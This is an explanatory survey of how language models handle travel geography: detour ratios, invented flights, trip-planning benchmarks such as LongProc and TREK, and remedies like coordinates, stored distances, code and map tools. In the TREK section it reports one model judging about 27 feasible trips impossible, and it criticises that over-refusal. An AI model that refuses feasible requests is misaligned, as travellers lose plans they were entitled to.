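*Can Compact Open-Weight Large Language Models Recover Mobility Events from Incomplete Trajectories?* (2026) asks small models to identify which gap in a person's recorded movements was a flight. One version of the prompt tells them to consider distance, speed and elapsed time, much as in the implied-speed test. But the data includes the elapsed time, so the task doesn't require knowledge of how long flights take.

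A new test of flight durations could avoid most of the problems with Iti-Validator by taking its reference times from timetables and using the same buffer, or none, in the prompt and the scoring program. It should also have models give durations and local arrival times separately.

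## Can language models put cities into a plausible route?

Language models can often name a sensible chain of cities between two places, but they are less reliable about whether each connection exists. In 2023, GPT-4 gave a realistic rail route from Serbia to Dublin, but other models have suggested nonstop flights that no airline operates. In a 2026 test that let models look up flights, the best of 15 models gave a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the trips that were possible, and most of its failures had little to do with geography.

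A good route needs connections that exist, an order of cities that doesn't waste distance, and dates that leave enough time for each stay. A route can meet one of these requirements and fail another. *Beyond ChatBots* (2023), a study of a planning tool built on a language model, describes a suggested flight from London to Kolkata with a stop in Dubai. The stop was reasonable, but the flight was supposed to land at "Kolkata Bhawanipur", an airport that doesn't exist.

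### Measuring a detour

The detour ratio shows how much distance the stops add:

detour ratio = length of the route through the stops / direct great-circle distance

A ratio of 1 means no detour at all. Sydney and Frankfurt are about 16,500 km apart, and a traveller between them normally has to stop somewhere. Here are a sensible stop and a wasteful one:

| Stop | First leg | Second leg | Total | Detour ratio |
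|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6,290 km | 10,280 km | 16,570 km | 1.00 |
| New York | 16,010 km | 6,190 km | 22,200 km | 1.35 |

Singapore lies almost exactly on the great circle and adds less than 100 km. New York adds about 5,700 km, or more than six hours at 900 km/h.

The ratio of route length to direct distance can exaggerate small detours. Flying from London to Paris via Amsterdam has a ratio of 2.2 but adds only about 420 km. On a round trip the direct distance is zero, so a tester has to compare the route with the shortest route through the same cities instead.

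### Flights that don't exist

Gadbail and colleagues, whose validator found many timing errors in itineraries, also asked models for real flights to see whether the timing would improve. The models suggested flights that don't exist, such as a direct flight to Doha from Surat, whose airport has very few international services. The researchers conclude that language models lack reliable data on flight networks. This is plausible, but they give only one example and no count, so it is unclear how often models invent flights.

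The Surat flight is a reasonable guess, since many flights connect Indian cities with the Gulf. To reject it, a model would need the information that no airline flies nonstop from Surat to Doha, and hardly anyone writes that down. A thousand airports form 499,500 pairs, most of them without a nonstop flight. If a route never appears in a model's training data, it may not exist, or it may just be obscure.

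Airline networks also change with every summer and winter timetable, and a web page announcing a new route can stay online for years after the airline drops the route. *Evaluating the Performance of RAG Methods for Conversational AI* (2025), a study of chatbots for airport staff, notes that airlines often reuse flight numbers, so training data can link one number to several destinations.

Researchers don't seem to have published a large test of which nonstop flights models can list. The closest result comes from Roberts and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 for all the airports with direct flights from Perth in Australia. Its first answer included only a few, with a note that the full list was too long, so they asked separately about airports inside and outside Australia. GPT-4 then listed 33 of the 40 correct airports and 12 wrong ones. Some of the 12 may once have had direct flights from Perth.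 Results for other airports could be quite different.

GPT-4 did better on Hong Kong's metro. It named every station that had opened by 2021, in the right order except where lines fork. Metro lines should be much easier to memorise than flights, because they change slowly and many web pages list their stations in order.

The prompt mattered here too. GPT-4 left out 30–40% of the stations when the researchers asked for coordinates without first asking for the stations' names. An omission from a model's list is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know the item, and the same applies to the seven missing airports.

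### Familiar routes and an abstract puzzle

For the trip from Serbia to Dublin, GPT-4 suggested Belgrade, Budapest, Vienna, Frankfurt, Brussels, London, Holyhead and Dublin. Straight lines between these cities add up to about 2,240 km, and the great circle from Belgrade to Dublin is 2,150 km, so the detour ratio is only 1.04.

The prompt allowed only trains, which made the route impossible because no railway crosses the Irish Sea. GPT-4 used a ferry for the last leg without pointing out the conflict, but most travellers would probably not mind.

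A rail route from Lyon to Warsaw shows why a high detour ratio isn't always a sign of a mistake. GPT-4's route went through Paris, Mannheim and Berlin, a distance of about 1,840 km measured in straight lines between stops, while Lyon and Warsaw are 1,380 km apart. The ratio of 1.34 is almost as high as for flying from Sydney to Frankfurt via New York. But the route closely matches the one Google Maps recommended, since many of France's fast trains run to and from Paris. Train routes should therefore be compared with the best available rail route.

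GPT-4 made more mistakes in the details. In Paris, it sent the traveller from Gare de Lyon to Gare de l'Est on metro line 14, which doesn't serve Gare de l'Est. For a trip across London, it named a correct bus but the wrong stop.

A language model can name the correct destination but give a route with impossible legs. Roberts and colleagues described a journey of about 15 stages from Sapporo in Japan to Helsinki, giving only directions, travel times and means of transport. GPT-4 first ended up in Sweden. It reached Helsinki after the researchers added hints, including a bowl of salmon soup at the destination. Its route included a four-hour ferry from Nagoya to Busan in South Korea. The two cities are about 710 km apart, so the ferry would need to average almost 180 km/h. GPT-4 described the soup as the final clue and a classic Finnish dish, so the correct answer is weak evidence that it could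 follow the route.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 a routing puzzle without any real geography. A tourist starts at hotel D and wants to visit eight attractions, labelled with letters, and return in the shortest time. The prompt lists 12 footpaths and how long each one takes:

| Path | Time | Path | Time | Path | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 5 | B–F | 4 | F–G | 1 |
| A–C | 1 | D–E | 2 | G–H | 4 |
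| B–C | 8 | D–G | 14 | G–I | 2 |
| B–E | 3 | E–G | 9 | H–I | 1 |

The shortest walk takes 38 units of time and goes D–E–B–A–C–A–B–F–G–I–H–I–G–F–B–E–D. It is easy to miss because it doubles back. From G, the direct path to the hotel takes 14, but going back through F, B and E takes only 10.

GPT-4 didn't find the shortest walk, and it also failed on a version that required the tourist to use every path. Its answers to the two versions took needlessly slow paths or missed required ones. It could convert the description into a correct table of connections, so it failed at searching for the best combination of paths, not at interpreting the map.

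This suggests that GPT-4 was better at joining familiar connections than at comparing many possible routes. Travel sites describe the train from Budapest to Vienna and the Eurostar from Brussels to London, so a model can recall these connections and put them in order, but no website describes the best route around points A to I.

However, the two tasks had different standards: any reasonable route to Dublin counted as a success, but only the shortest walk solved the puzzle. GPT-4 might also have failed if asked for the fastest rail route to Dublin. A fairer comparison would use the same network twice, first with the real city names and then with letters. Roberts and colleagues leave open how much GPT-4 memorised and how much it reasoned.

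For a trip from London to Barcelona, GPT-4 gave times for the individual legs that agreed well with Google Maps and add up to 9 h 15 min. It also allowed 30 minutes for each of three changes, which should bring the total to 10 h 45 min, but it gave a total of 9 h 45 min.

### Trip planning with a list of flights

Some tests remove the need to remember flights by listing them in the prompt. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LongProc*, gave models a list of direct flights between European cities and asked for a trip that fits a set of dates. One example is a 20-day trip with these stays:

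| City | Length of stay | Fixed dates |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 7 days | None |
| Split | 7 days | None |
| Munich | 6 days | None |
| Lyon | 2 days | Days 13–14 |
| Manchester | 2 days | Days 19–20 |

The stays add up to 24 days, but they fit into 20 because each of the four travel days counts for both cities. The prompt lists eight flights:

- Hamburg to Split, Munich and Manchester
- Split to Munich and Lyon
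- Lyon to Munich
- Munich to Manchester
- Manchester to Split

The prompt also teaches the model a search method, which is to try one city at a time and go back whenever the plan gets stuck:

1. Stay in Hamburg on days 1–7.
2. Try Munich on days 7–12. Split would have to come next, but the list has no flight from Munich to Split, so this fails.
3. Go back and try Split on days 7–13. A flight from Split reaches Lyon on day 13, as required.
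4. Continue to Munich on days 14–19 and Manchester on days 19–20.

Solving this takes no geographic knowledge, because the task would be the same if letters replaced the city names. Such knowledge could even mislead a model, since airlines that fly from Split to Munich normally also fly back, but the list has no return flight. The shortest order for visiting the cities between Hamburg and Manchester is Munich, Split and then Lyon, but the correct route is about 700 km longer.

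Ye and colleagues used 100 problems that take about 1,200 tokens to work through and 100 harder ones that take about 5,300. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Shorter problems solved | Longer problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 54% | 22% |

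The two R1 models, which reason before they answer, did best on the longer problems. On the shorter ones, they often ran out of tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B finished only 56% of its answers within the 16,000-token limit, but 96% of the finished ones were correct.

People did much better than the models on the longer problems. Members of the research team who hadn't helped create the task solved 32 of 35, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 14 and GPT-4o solved 5. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do far better.

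Models can invent flights even when they are given a list to choose from. Ye and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4o's errors on the longer problems. Ten involved direct flights that weren't on the list, and eight were search mistakes, such as skipping an option or losing track of the plan. GPT-4o rarely made such errors on the shorter problems, so problem length seems to matter more than the format of the list.

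Sometimes the correct answer is that no route exists. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) includes puzzles of this kind with lettered cities. In one, there are six one-way flights, and the question is whether a traveller can get from F to I. The only flight from F goes to H, the only flight from H goes to K, and no flight leaves K. The traveller therefore can't reach I, but the sample answer in the paper is "yes".

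### Searching for flights and refusing impossible trips

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, *TREK*, which includes both flight searches and requests that can't be met. They tested 15 models as agents, meaning the models could use search tools over many steps before submitting a plan. Each agent could make up to 15 searches for flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. A separate tool, which didn't count toward that limit, calculated the minimum travel time between two places.

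The 375 cities and their airports are real, but the researchers invented the flights, prices and hotels. A model therefore can't succeed by remembering real timetables. Of the 800 requests, 533 are possible and 267 are not. The impossible ones fall into three groups of 89:

- The request names a hotel, attraction or type of car that isn't in the database.
- No direct flight connects two of the cities, and connections aren't allowed.
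- The budget is too small.

A program scores the plans with fixed rules. A plan counts as fully correct only if it passes every check, from the budget to the opening hours of museums. For an impossible request, the agent must refuse and give the right reason. These are the results for seven of the models, with two of the checks that matter most for routes:

| Model | Possible trips: fully correct plan | Impossible trips: correct refusal | Multi-city trips that left out a city | Plans that failed the travel-time check |
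|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 97.0% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1% | 93.6% | 9.9% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5 | 13.1% | 91.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 7.5% | 86.9% | 26.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 91.0% | 6.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.4% | 23.2% | 47.2% | 93.8% |
| Nova-Pro | 0.0% | 59.9% | 37.9% | 89.5% |

The median model produced a fully correct plan for only 6.6% of the possible trips. The test included no Claude or Gemini models.

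GPT-5.6 plans routes better than its score of 46.2% suggests. Its most common failure by far was ignoring needs that the request only implied, such as a pet-friendly hotel for someone travelling with a dog. The model failed this check on 53.7% of the trips where the check applied, compared with 13.3% for travel times. The researchers decided which facilities each type of traveller needs, and they acknowledge that no survey supports their exact lists.

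The travel-time check separates the models more clearly. It tests whether consecutive events on the same day leave enough time to get from one to the next. For a flight, the minimum is the flying time at 700 km/h plus three hours for airports and transfers. Events without a readable time also count as failures, so some failures may be omissions.

Models sometimes produced unworkable schedules even when they had access to the correct travel times. Qwen3-Next-80B used the travel-time tool on 95.6% of the requests, more than any other model, but had the highest failure rate on this check.

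Qi and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the best models have nearly solved the problem of ordering cities. The error rate they cite, 0.4% for GPT-5.6, comes from trips with a single destination, so there are no cities to put in order. For trips with several cities, the check covers only whether the plan includes them all. A plan that zigzags across a continent could get full marks if it stayed within the budget and the time limits.

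The instructions and the search tool also make it easier to get high refusal scores. One impossible request asks for a round trip from Addis Ababa in Ethiopia to Fort-de-France in Martinique. The instructions tell the agent that a leg can't be flown if the search finds no direct flight, and they list the three acceptable reasons for refusing, so the agent only has to notice that the search returned nothing. Knowing from memory that no airline flies this route would be much harder. A real traveller could probably change planes in Paris, with a detour ratio of about 1.15.

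Correct refusals are also less useful if a model refuses too often. GPT-5.6 failed to recognize eight of the 267 impossible requests. It misclassified 4.4% of all 800 requests, or about 35, which implies that it also judged about 27 possible trips to be impossible.

Real-world knowledge sometimes hurt the agents, as it could in the European task. For a trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki, Nova-Pro booked the right hotels but added visits to Hagia Sophia and the White Tower. The plan failed because these real landmarks are not in the invented database.

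Earlier benchmarks produced lower scores. Qi and colleagues cite TravelPlanner, a 2024 test in which an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo gave a fully valid plan for 0.6% of requests. They also cite NATURAL PLAN, in which every model scored below 5% on trips through ten cities. Ye and colleagues took their European task from that benchmark. Comparing these figures with GPT-5.6's 46.2% doesn't measure progress, because the tasks and scoring differ too much.

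Other benchmarks from 2026 focus on different parts of trip planning. TravelEval simulates a whole trip to judge its quality, TravelBench grades conversations based on data from the Chinese map service Amap, and GroupTravelBench covers trips for several people. Like TREK, they test much more than geography, so a low overall score on any of them may not be due to a bad route.

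## What makes the answers more accurate?

Map tools improve geographic answers far more than longer reasoning does. In November 2026, *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 70 questions about places, routes and directions in West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. The model scored 3.1% from memory and 99.3% with map tools. Longer reasoning without tools raised the score only to 4.3%.

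The gain would be smaller for a question like the distance from Tokyo to Dubai, which models can already estimate from memory. LimoBench requires more precise answers, with coordinates correct to within 50 metres and route lengths to within 1%.

Each remedy repairs a different step between the question and the answer:

| Remedy | What it repairs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the prompt | Poor knowledge of where cities are | Arithmetic, or coordinates for the wrong city |
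| A store of distances | Location knowledge and arithmetic | Missing or misnamed places |
| Training on geographic questions | Some calculations | Other skills may get worse |
| Geometry as a separate input | Calculation from known locations | Results are only approximate |
| Code | Arithmetic | Wrong numbers go in |
| A flight database | Knowledge of durations and timetables | The model may misread the data |

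### Adding coordinates to the question

Truong and colleagues added coordinates to questions from MapEval, an earlier benchmark about trips and places. They looked up every place with Google Maps and kept the 66 of 200 questions for which all the lookups worked. GPT-4.1's score rose from 75.8% to 81.8%, a gain of four questions.

All 12 remaining errors were on questions about points of interest, such as finding restaurants near a museum. The museum's coordinates don't show which restaurants are nearby, so supplying coordinates may not fix these errors. It is also unclear whether coordinates would help as much on the other 134 questions, which may involve more obscure places that models know less well and map services are more likely to miss.

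The gain was larger on the 22 questions designed to expose direction biases. Coordinates raised GPT-4.1's score on these from nine correct answers to 14, a gain of 22.7 percentage points. The only remaining errors were on the eight questions with the probable scoring error.

### Looking up stored distances

Another approach is to store the distances themselves. *DistRAG* (Schneider, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) does this for Australian towns and cities. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant information and gives it to the model along with the question.

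The distances form a graph, a network in which each city is a point and each link between two cities carries a distance. The whole graph would make a long prompt, so the researchers tried two ways of selecting the relevant part:

- **Similarity search:** A program converts the question and every link into lists of numbers that reflect their wording and meaning. It then gives the model the ten links most similar to the question.
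- **Database query:** The model translates the question into SPARQL, a database language, and the database looks up the answer.

The researchers compared both methods with GPT-4 alone on 60 questions, 20 of each type. The errors below are the square roots of the published mean squared errors, so a few very bad answers can dominate them:

| Question | GPT-4 alone | Similarity search | Database query |
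|---|---|---|---|
| How far is A from B? | 318 km | 0 km | 0 km |
| How far is A from its closest city? | 175 km | 55 km | 0 km |
| Which city is as far from C as A is from B? | 6,400 km | 9,100 km | No answers |

Similarity search probably did poorly on the second type because it compares text rather than distances. The ten links it selects may all mention city A but leave out the link to A's closest neighbour.

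The errors on the third type are too large for Australia, where no two towns are much more than 4,000 km apart. Some answers must have been placed on another continent. Either the models named foreign cities, or the program that located their answers confused places with the same name, such as Perth in Australia and Perth in Scotland.

The database method answered none of the questions of the third type until the researchers gave GPT-4 a template for the query. With the template, it got all 20 right, so GPT-4 could fill in a complex query but not design one.

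Missing links made both methods refuse more often. The database method was more sensitive to these gaps, but Schneider and colleagues report that it was right whenever it answered. That is surprising for questions about the closest city, because a query on an incomplete graph could return the second-closest city without warning.

Names can also cause failures. The database stores Mount Isa as "Mount_Isa", so a query for "Mt_Isa" would find nothing. Similarity search handles such variations better.

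A stored distance can also be wrong, and a model that retrieves it will repeat the mistake. The paper's example link gives 160 km between Newcastle and Sydney, which is close to the driving distance, but the straight-line distance is about 117 km.

The number of distances between cities also grows quickly as cities are added. The 32,709 cities in the list that Truong and colleagues used have about 535 million distances between them. Storing one pair of coordinates per city and calculating distances when needed is much more practical.

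### Training on geographic questions

Truong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B on 34,680 questions from their benchmark. Its average score on the nine coordinate tasks rose by 4.3 points, from 53.1% to 57.4%, while its average on the eight tasks that require knowledge of real places fell by 1.6 points. The averages hide much larger changes:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
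| Find the outlier among five cities | 8.1% | 64.6% |
| Area of a polygon | 0.0% | 25.9% |
| Point partway along a route | 6.4% | 25.3% |
| Distance from coordinates | 97.8% | 94.2% |
| Closest of four cities | 24.2% | 15.4% |
| Bearing from coordinates | 90.5% | 78.2% |
| Tell apart cities with the same name | 99.7% | 82.6% |
| Direction from city names | 42.5% | 22.9% |
| Group cities by continent | 99.7% | 74.5% |

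Training made the model worse at the tasks most like a traveller's questions. Its average error when working out distances from coordinates rose from 2.2% to 5.8%, and it also became less accurate at finding bearings, directions and the closest city.

The largest gain, on finding the outlier among five cities, may not mean the model got better at geography. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the original score of 8.1% suggests that the model was answering in the wrong format or misunderstanding the task. Without this task, the average for real-world knowledge falls by about ten points instead of 1.6.

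Truong and colleagues conclude that training strengthens calculation but weakens world knowledge. The drop in accuracy on bearings doesn't fit that conclusion, since that task supplies the coordinates. These results come from one model and one training run, so a different mix of training questions might avoid some of the losses.

### Giving the model geometry instead of digits

A language model normally receives coordinates as text, so it has to calculate with strings of digits. Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues (2026), in *From Symbolic to Geometric*, gave a model locations in a different form. Their Spatial Language Model works as follows:

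1. A separate program, Geo2Vec, converts the position and shape of a place into a list of numbers.
2. A small adapter network converts this list into the form that the language model uses internally for words.
3. The result takes up a single position in the prompt, where the digits would otherwise be.
4. The model estimates the quantities it needs, such as the distance to each of three roads, and writes them down before it answers.

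The researchers built the system on Qwen3-8B and trained it with about 30,000 questions. They also trained an ordinary Qwen3-8B on the same questions, with coordinates as text. These results are for distances between points and roads in Beijing, with errors apparently in metres:

| Model | Average error | Closest road correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, coordinates as text | 7,816 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, coordinates as text, with training | 6,392 | 20.3% |
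| Gemini 2.5 Flash, coordinates as text | 2,600 | 71.9% |
| Spatial Language Model | 785 | 80.5% |

The trained text version had eight times the error of the Spatial Language Model, so most of the improvement came from the new input rather than the training questions. The system also worked on questions with six or seven places, although its training questions had at most five.

The comparison with other companies' models is less fair because, as Chu and colleagues note, these models tended to answer without working through the problem. ChatGPT 5.1 had an average error of about 23,000 on the same Beijing distances, whereas GPT-5.1 calculated distances between two points almost perfectly in GPSBench. A road is also harder to handle as text because it consists of many points.

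The new input doesn't help a model remember where a city is. In these tests, the researchers replaced place names with index numbers and supplied the exact geometry. The tests also didn't include distances between pairs of cities.

The system's main advantage over tools is speed. It took 1.9 seconds per question and wrote about 31 tokens, while a version of Qwen3-8B that called a distance function took 22.1 seconds and wrote about 1,000. Chu and colleagues didn't compare the accuracy of the two. A distance function is practically exact when it receives the right locations, so the system's average error of 785 metres is a lot to accept to save 20 seconds.

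### What code can't fix

The haversine formula takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
from math import radians, sin, cos, asin, sqrt

def distance(lat1, lon1, lat2, lon2):
    p1, p2 = radians(lat1), radians(lat2)
    dlon = radians(lon2 - lon1)
    h = sin((p2 - p1) / 2)**2 + cos(p1) * cos(p2) * sin(dlon / 2)**2
    return 2 * 6371 * asin(sqrt(h))
```

Given the coordinates of Narita and Dubai, this function always returns 7,979 km. But it can't detect that a model has entered the coordinates of San Jose, California, when the traveller meant San José, Costa Rica. Code that repairs the timing of an itinerary has the same weakness, because it can't check whether the cities in the itinerary are the ones the traveller wanted.

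Böckling and colleagues separated the effect of better facts from that of better arithmetic. They gave models the same geographic questions under different conditions, with these shares of correct answers:

| Model | Memory only | Web search and code | Map database and code | Facts in the prompt | Facts and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5% | 23.2% | 49.0% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.7% | 31.8% | 47.0% | 50.3% | 63.3% |
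| gpt-oss-120B | 12.4% | 26.9% | 40.7% | 51.0% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 27.2% | 29.5% | 57.0% | 60.2% |

For these four models, putting the facts in the prompt added 31 to 39 percentage points, and code added another 3 to 16. When the models had to find the facts in a map database themselves, they scored 16 to 31 points lower than when they were given them, so finding the right record was a large part of the problem.

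Böckling and colleagues conclude that calculation is the main obstacle, because models still got a third of the questions wrong with facts and code. Their conclusion applies less to distances and directions between cities. The hardest questions were about map-grid codes, where models averaged 11%, and many others asked for the population within a given radius. On direction questions, the average rose from 33% when models answered from memory to 85% when they had facts and code.

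Tools also have to include the functions a task needs. When Choudhary and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna a different set of map tools that had no function for routes, it scored 0% on route questions. With the researchers' own tools, the model used 7.7 times as many tokens as it did without tools, but its average response took only 0.2 seconds longer.

The 99.3% score measures how well the model uses the tools, not how accurate the map is. The reference answers come from the same map data and software as the tools, so an answer that repeats an error in the map counts as correct.

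A model can still make errors by using a tool correctly on the wrong place. GPT-6 Luna scored 95.8% on 12 extra questions with nicknames and descriptions. Two of its three mistakes across all runs were directions involving the wrong Starbucks.

### When the lookup returns the wrong place

A geocoder, the service that turns a name or address into coordinates, can itself return the wrong place. *Wrong yet Confident* (2026) reports ten cases in which the geocoder HERE returned a nearby business or landmark instead of a home address. One result was 107 km from the address, but HERE still put it in its most precise category.

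A small mismatch between a request and the geocoder's records can also make the geocoder miss a place. Puerto Rico has its own country code, PR, but the geocoder Nominatim lists the island under the United States, so searches restricted to PR found nothing.

Ambiguous names can cause far larger errors. *GeoContext* (2026) asks models where a photograph was taken and scores each answer by geocoding the place named. If a model answers "Soho", the geocoder could place it in London or New York. At first, the scoring program searched the whole world when it found no match near the city the model had named. Rejecting matches far from that city reduced the number of errors over 1,000 km from 976 to 459. The researchers found this fault only by reading individual answers, because the averages looked plausible.

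### Reading what a tool returns

Even when a tool returns the right data, the model has to read it correctly. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, gave 15 models long responses from real online services and asked 1,298 questions about them. The models either answered directly or wrote code to extract the answer. GPT-4o's results depended on the type of question, illustrated here with flights:

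| Task | Example | Direct answer | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one value | How long is this flight? | 91% | 73% |
| Select matching entries | Which flights leave before noon? | 44% | 64% |
| Combine several entries | What is the average duration? | 46% | 74% |

A model with a flight database should read a single duration directly but use code to compare many flights. The direct-answer prompt asked for only the answer, so models had to filter and count without showing their work. Asking them to reason step by step improved the results on questions that required filtering and counting.

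When the response data grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. Cutting the data down to the relevant fields raised scores by 8 to 38 points, although the researchers used the known answers to decide which fields to keep.

One common error was reading the right kind of value from the wrong entry, such as the size of a different hotel room. With flights, a model could give the duration of another departure on the same route. Checking the implied speed wouldn't catch this error because the duration would look realistic.

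Kate and colleagues used flight data from seat maps, not timetables, so their study doesn't measure how well models read flight times. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Small models can fail even when a program does most of the work. *Can Compact Open-Weight Large Language Models Recover Mobility Events from Incomplete Trajectories?*, from October 2026, tested Google's Gemma 4 E2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on phone location records from 30 air trips in the United States. The researchers deleted records near the departure airport, the arrival airport or both, and split the task into two stages:

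1. The model sees the distance, speed and elapsed time between consecutive records and chooses the gap that contains the flight.
2. A program takes the airport table and lists the five airports nearest to each end of that gap, with their distances. The model picks one airport from each list.

With three versions of each trip, four prompts and two models, the test had 720 requests. The models chose the right gap in 66 of them (9.2%) and both correct airports in 14 (1.9%). They did best with the most detailed prompt, but even then chose both correct airports only 3.3% of the time.

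The models got the departure airport right in 31.4% of requests and the arrival airport in 10.7%. They may often have chosen a short trip near the departure airport instead of the flight. Both lists would then contain airports in the departure area, so a model could get the departure airport right but not the arrival airport.

Most requests failed at the first stage, so the airport table wasn't the main problem. Even when the models had the right gap, they chose at least one wrong airport in 52 of 66 cases. Some of these errors may have been unavoidable, because the nearest airport to the remaining records isn't always the one the traveller used. The models also had to choose an airport even when the evidence was weak. The paper doesn't compare the models with a simple program that picks the fastest long jump and the nearest airports, so it is unclear how hard the task was.

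### Portland to Toronto, three ways

Suppose a traveller in Oregon asks, "How far is Portland from Toronto?" The correct great-circle distance is 3,393 km.

A model working from memory has to decide which Portland the traveller means, recall the coordinates and calculate the distance. Rough coordinates are good enough here, since rounding them to a tenth of a degree gives 3,392 km. But choosing Portland in Maine gives about 734 km, which is 78% too low. The model may also skip the calculation and recall a driving distance instead.

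The prompt can give coordinates, such as 45.5202° N, 122.6742° W for Portland, Oregon, and 43.6532° N, 79.3832° W for Toronto. The model then doesn't have to guess which Portland is meant, but it can still make a mistake in the arithmetic. If the person who wrote the prompt looked up Portland, Maine, by mistake, even a perfect calculation will give the wrong distance, 734 km.

**With a tool**, the model searches for both cities and passes their coordinates to a distance function. This eliminates arithmetic errors, but a search for "Portland" can still return the city in Maine. The model can also make a mistake when it retypes the coordinates. If it leaves out the minus sign that marks Portland's longitude as west, the function returns 9,863 km.

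| Possible error | From memory | With coordinates | With a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong Portland | Yes | Only if the prompt has the wrong coordinates | Yes |
| Poorly remembered location | Yes | No | No |
| Arithmetic mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missing minus sign | Yes | Yes | Only if the model copies the coordinates |

The correct distance gives a flying time of 4 h 16 min in still air, at 900 km/h with half an hour for climb and descent. The model needs a current timetable to find out whether a nonstop flight exists and when it leaves. Writing "Portland, Oregon" in the question is the easiest way to prevent the 78% error, whichever method the model uses.
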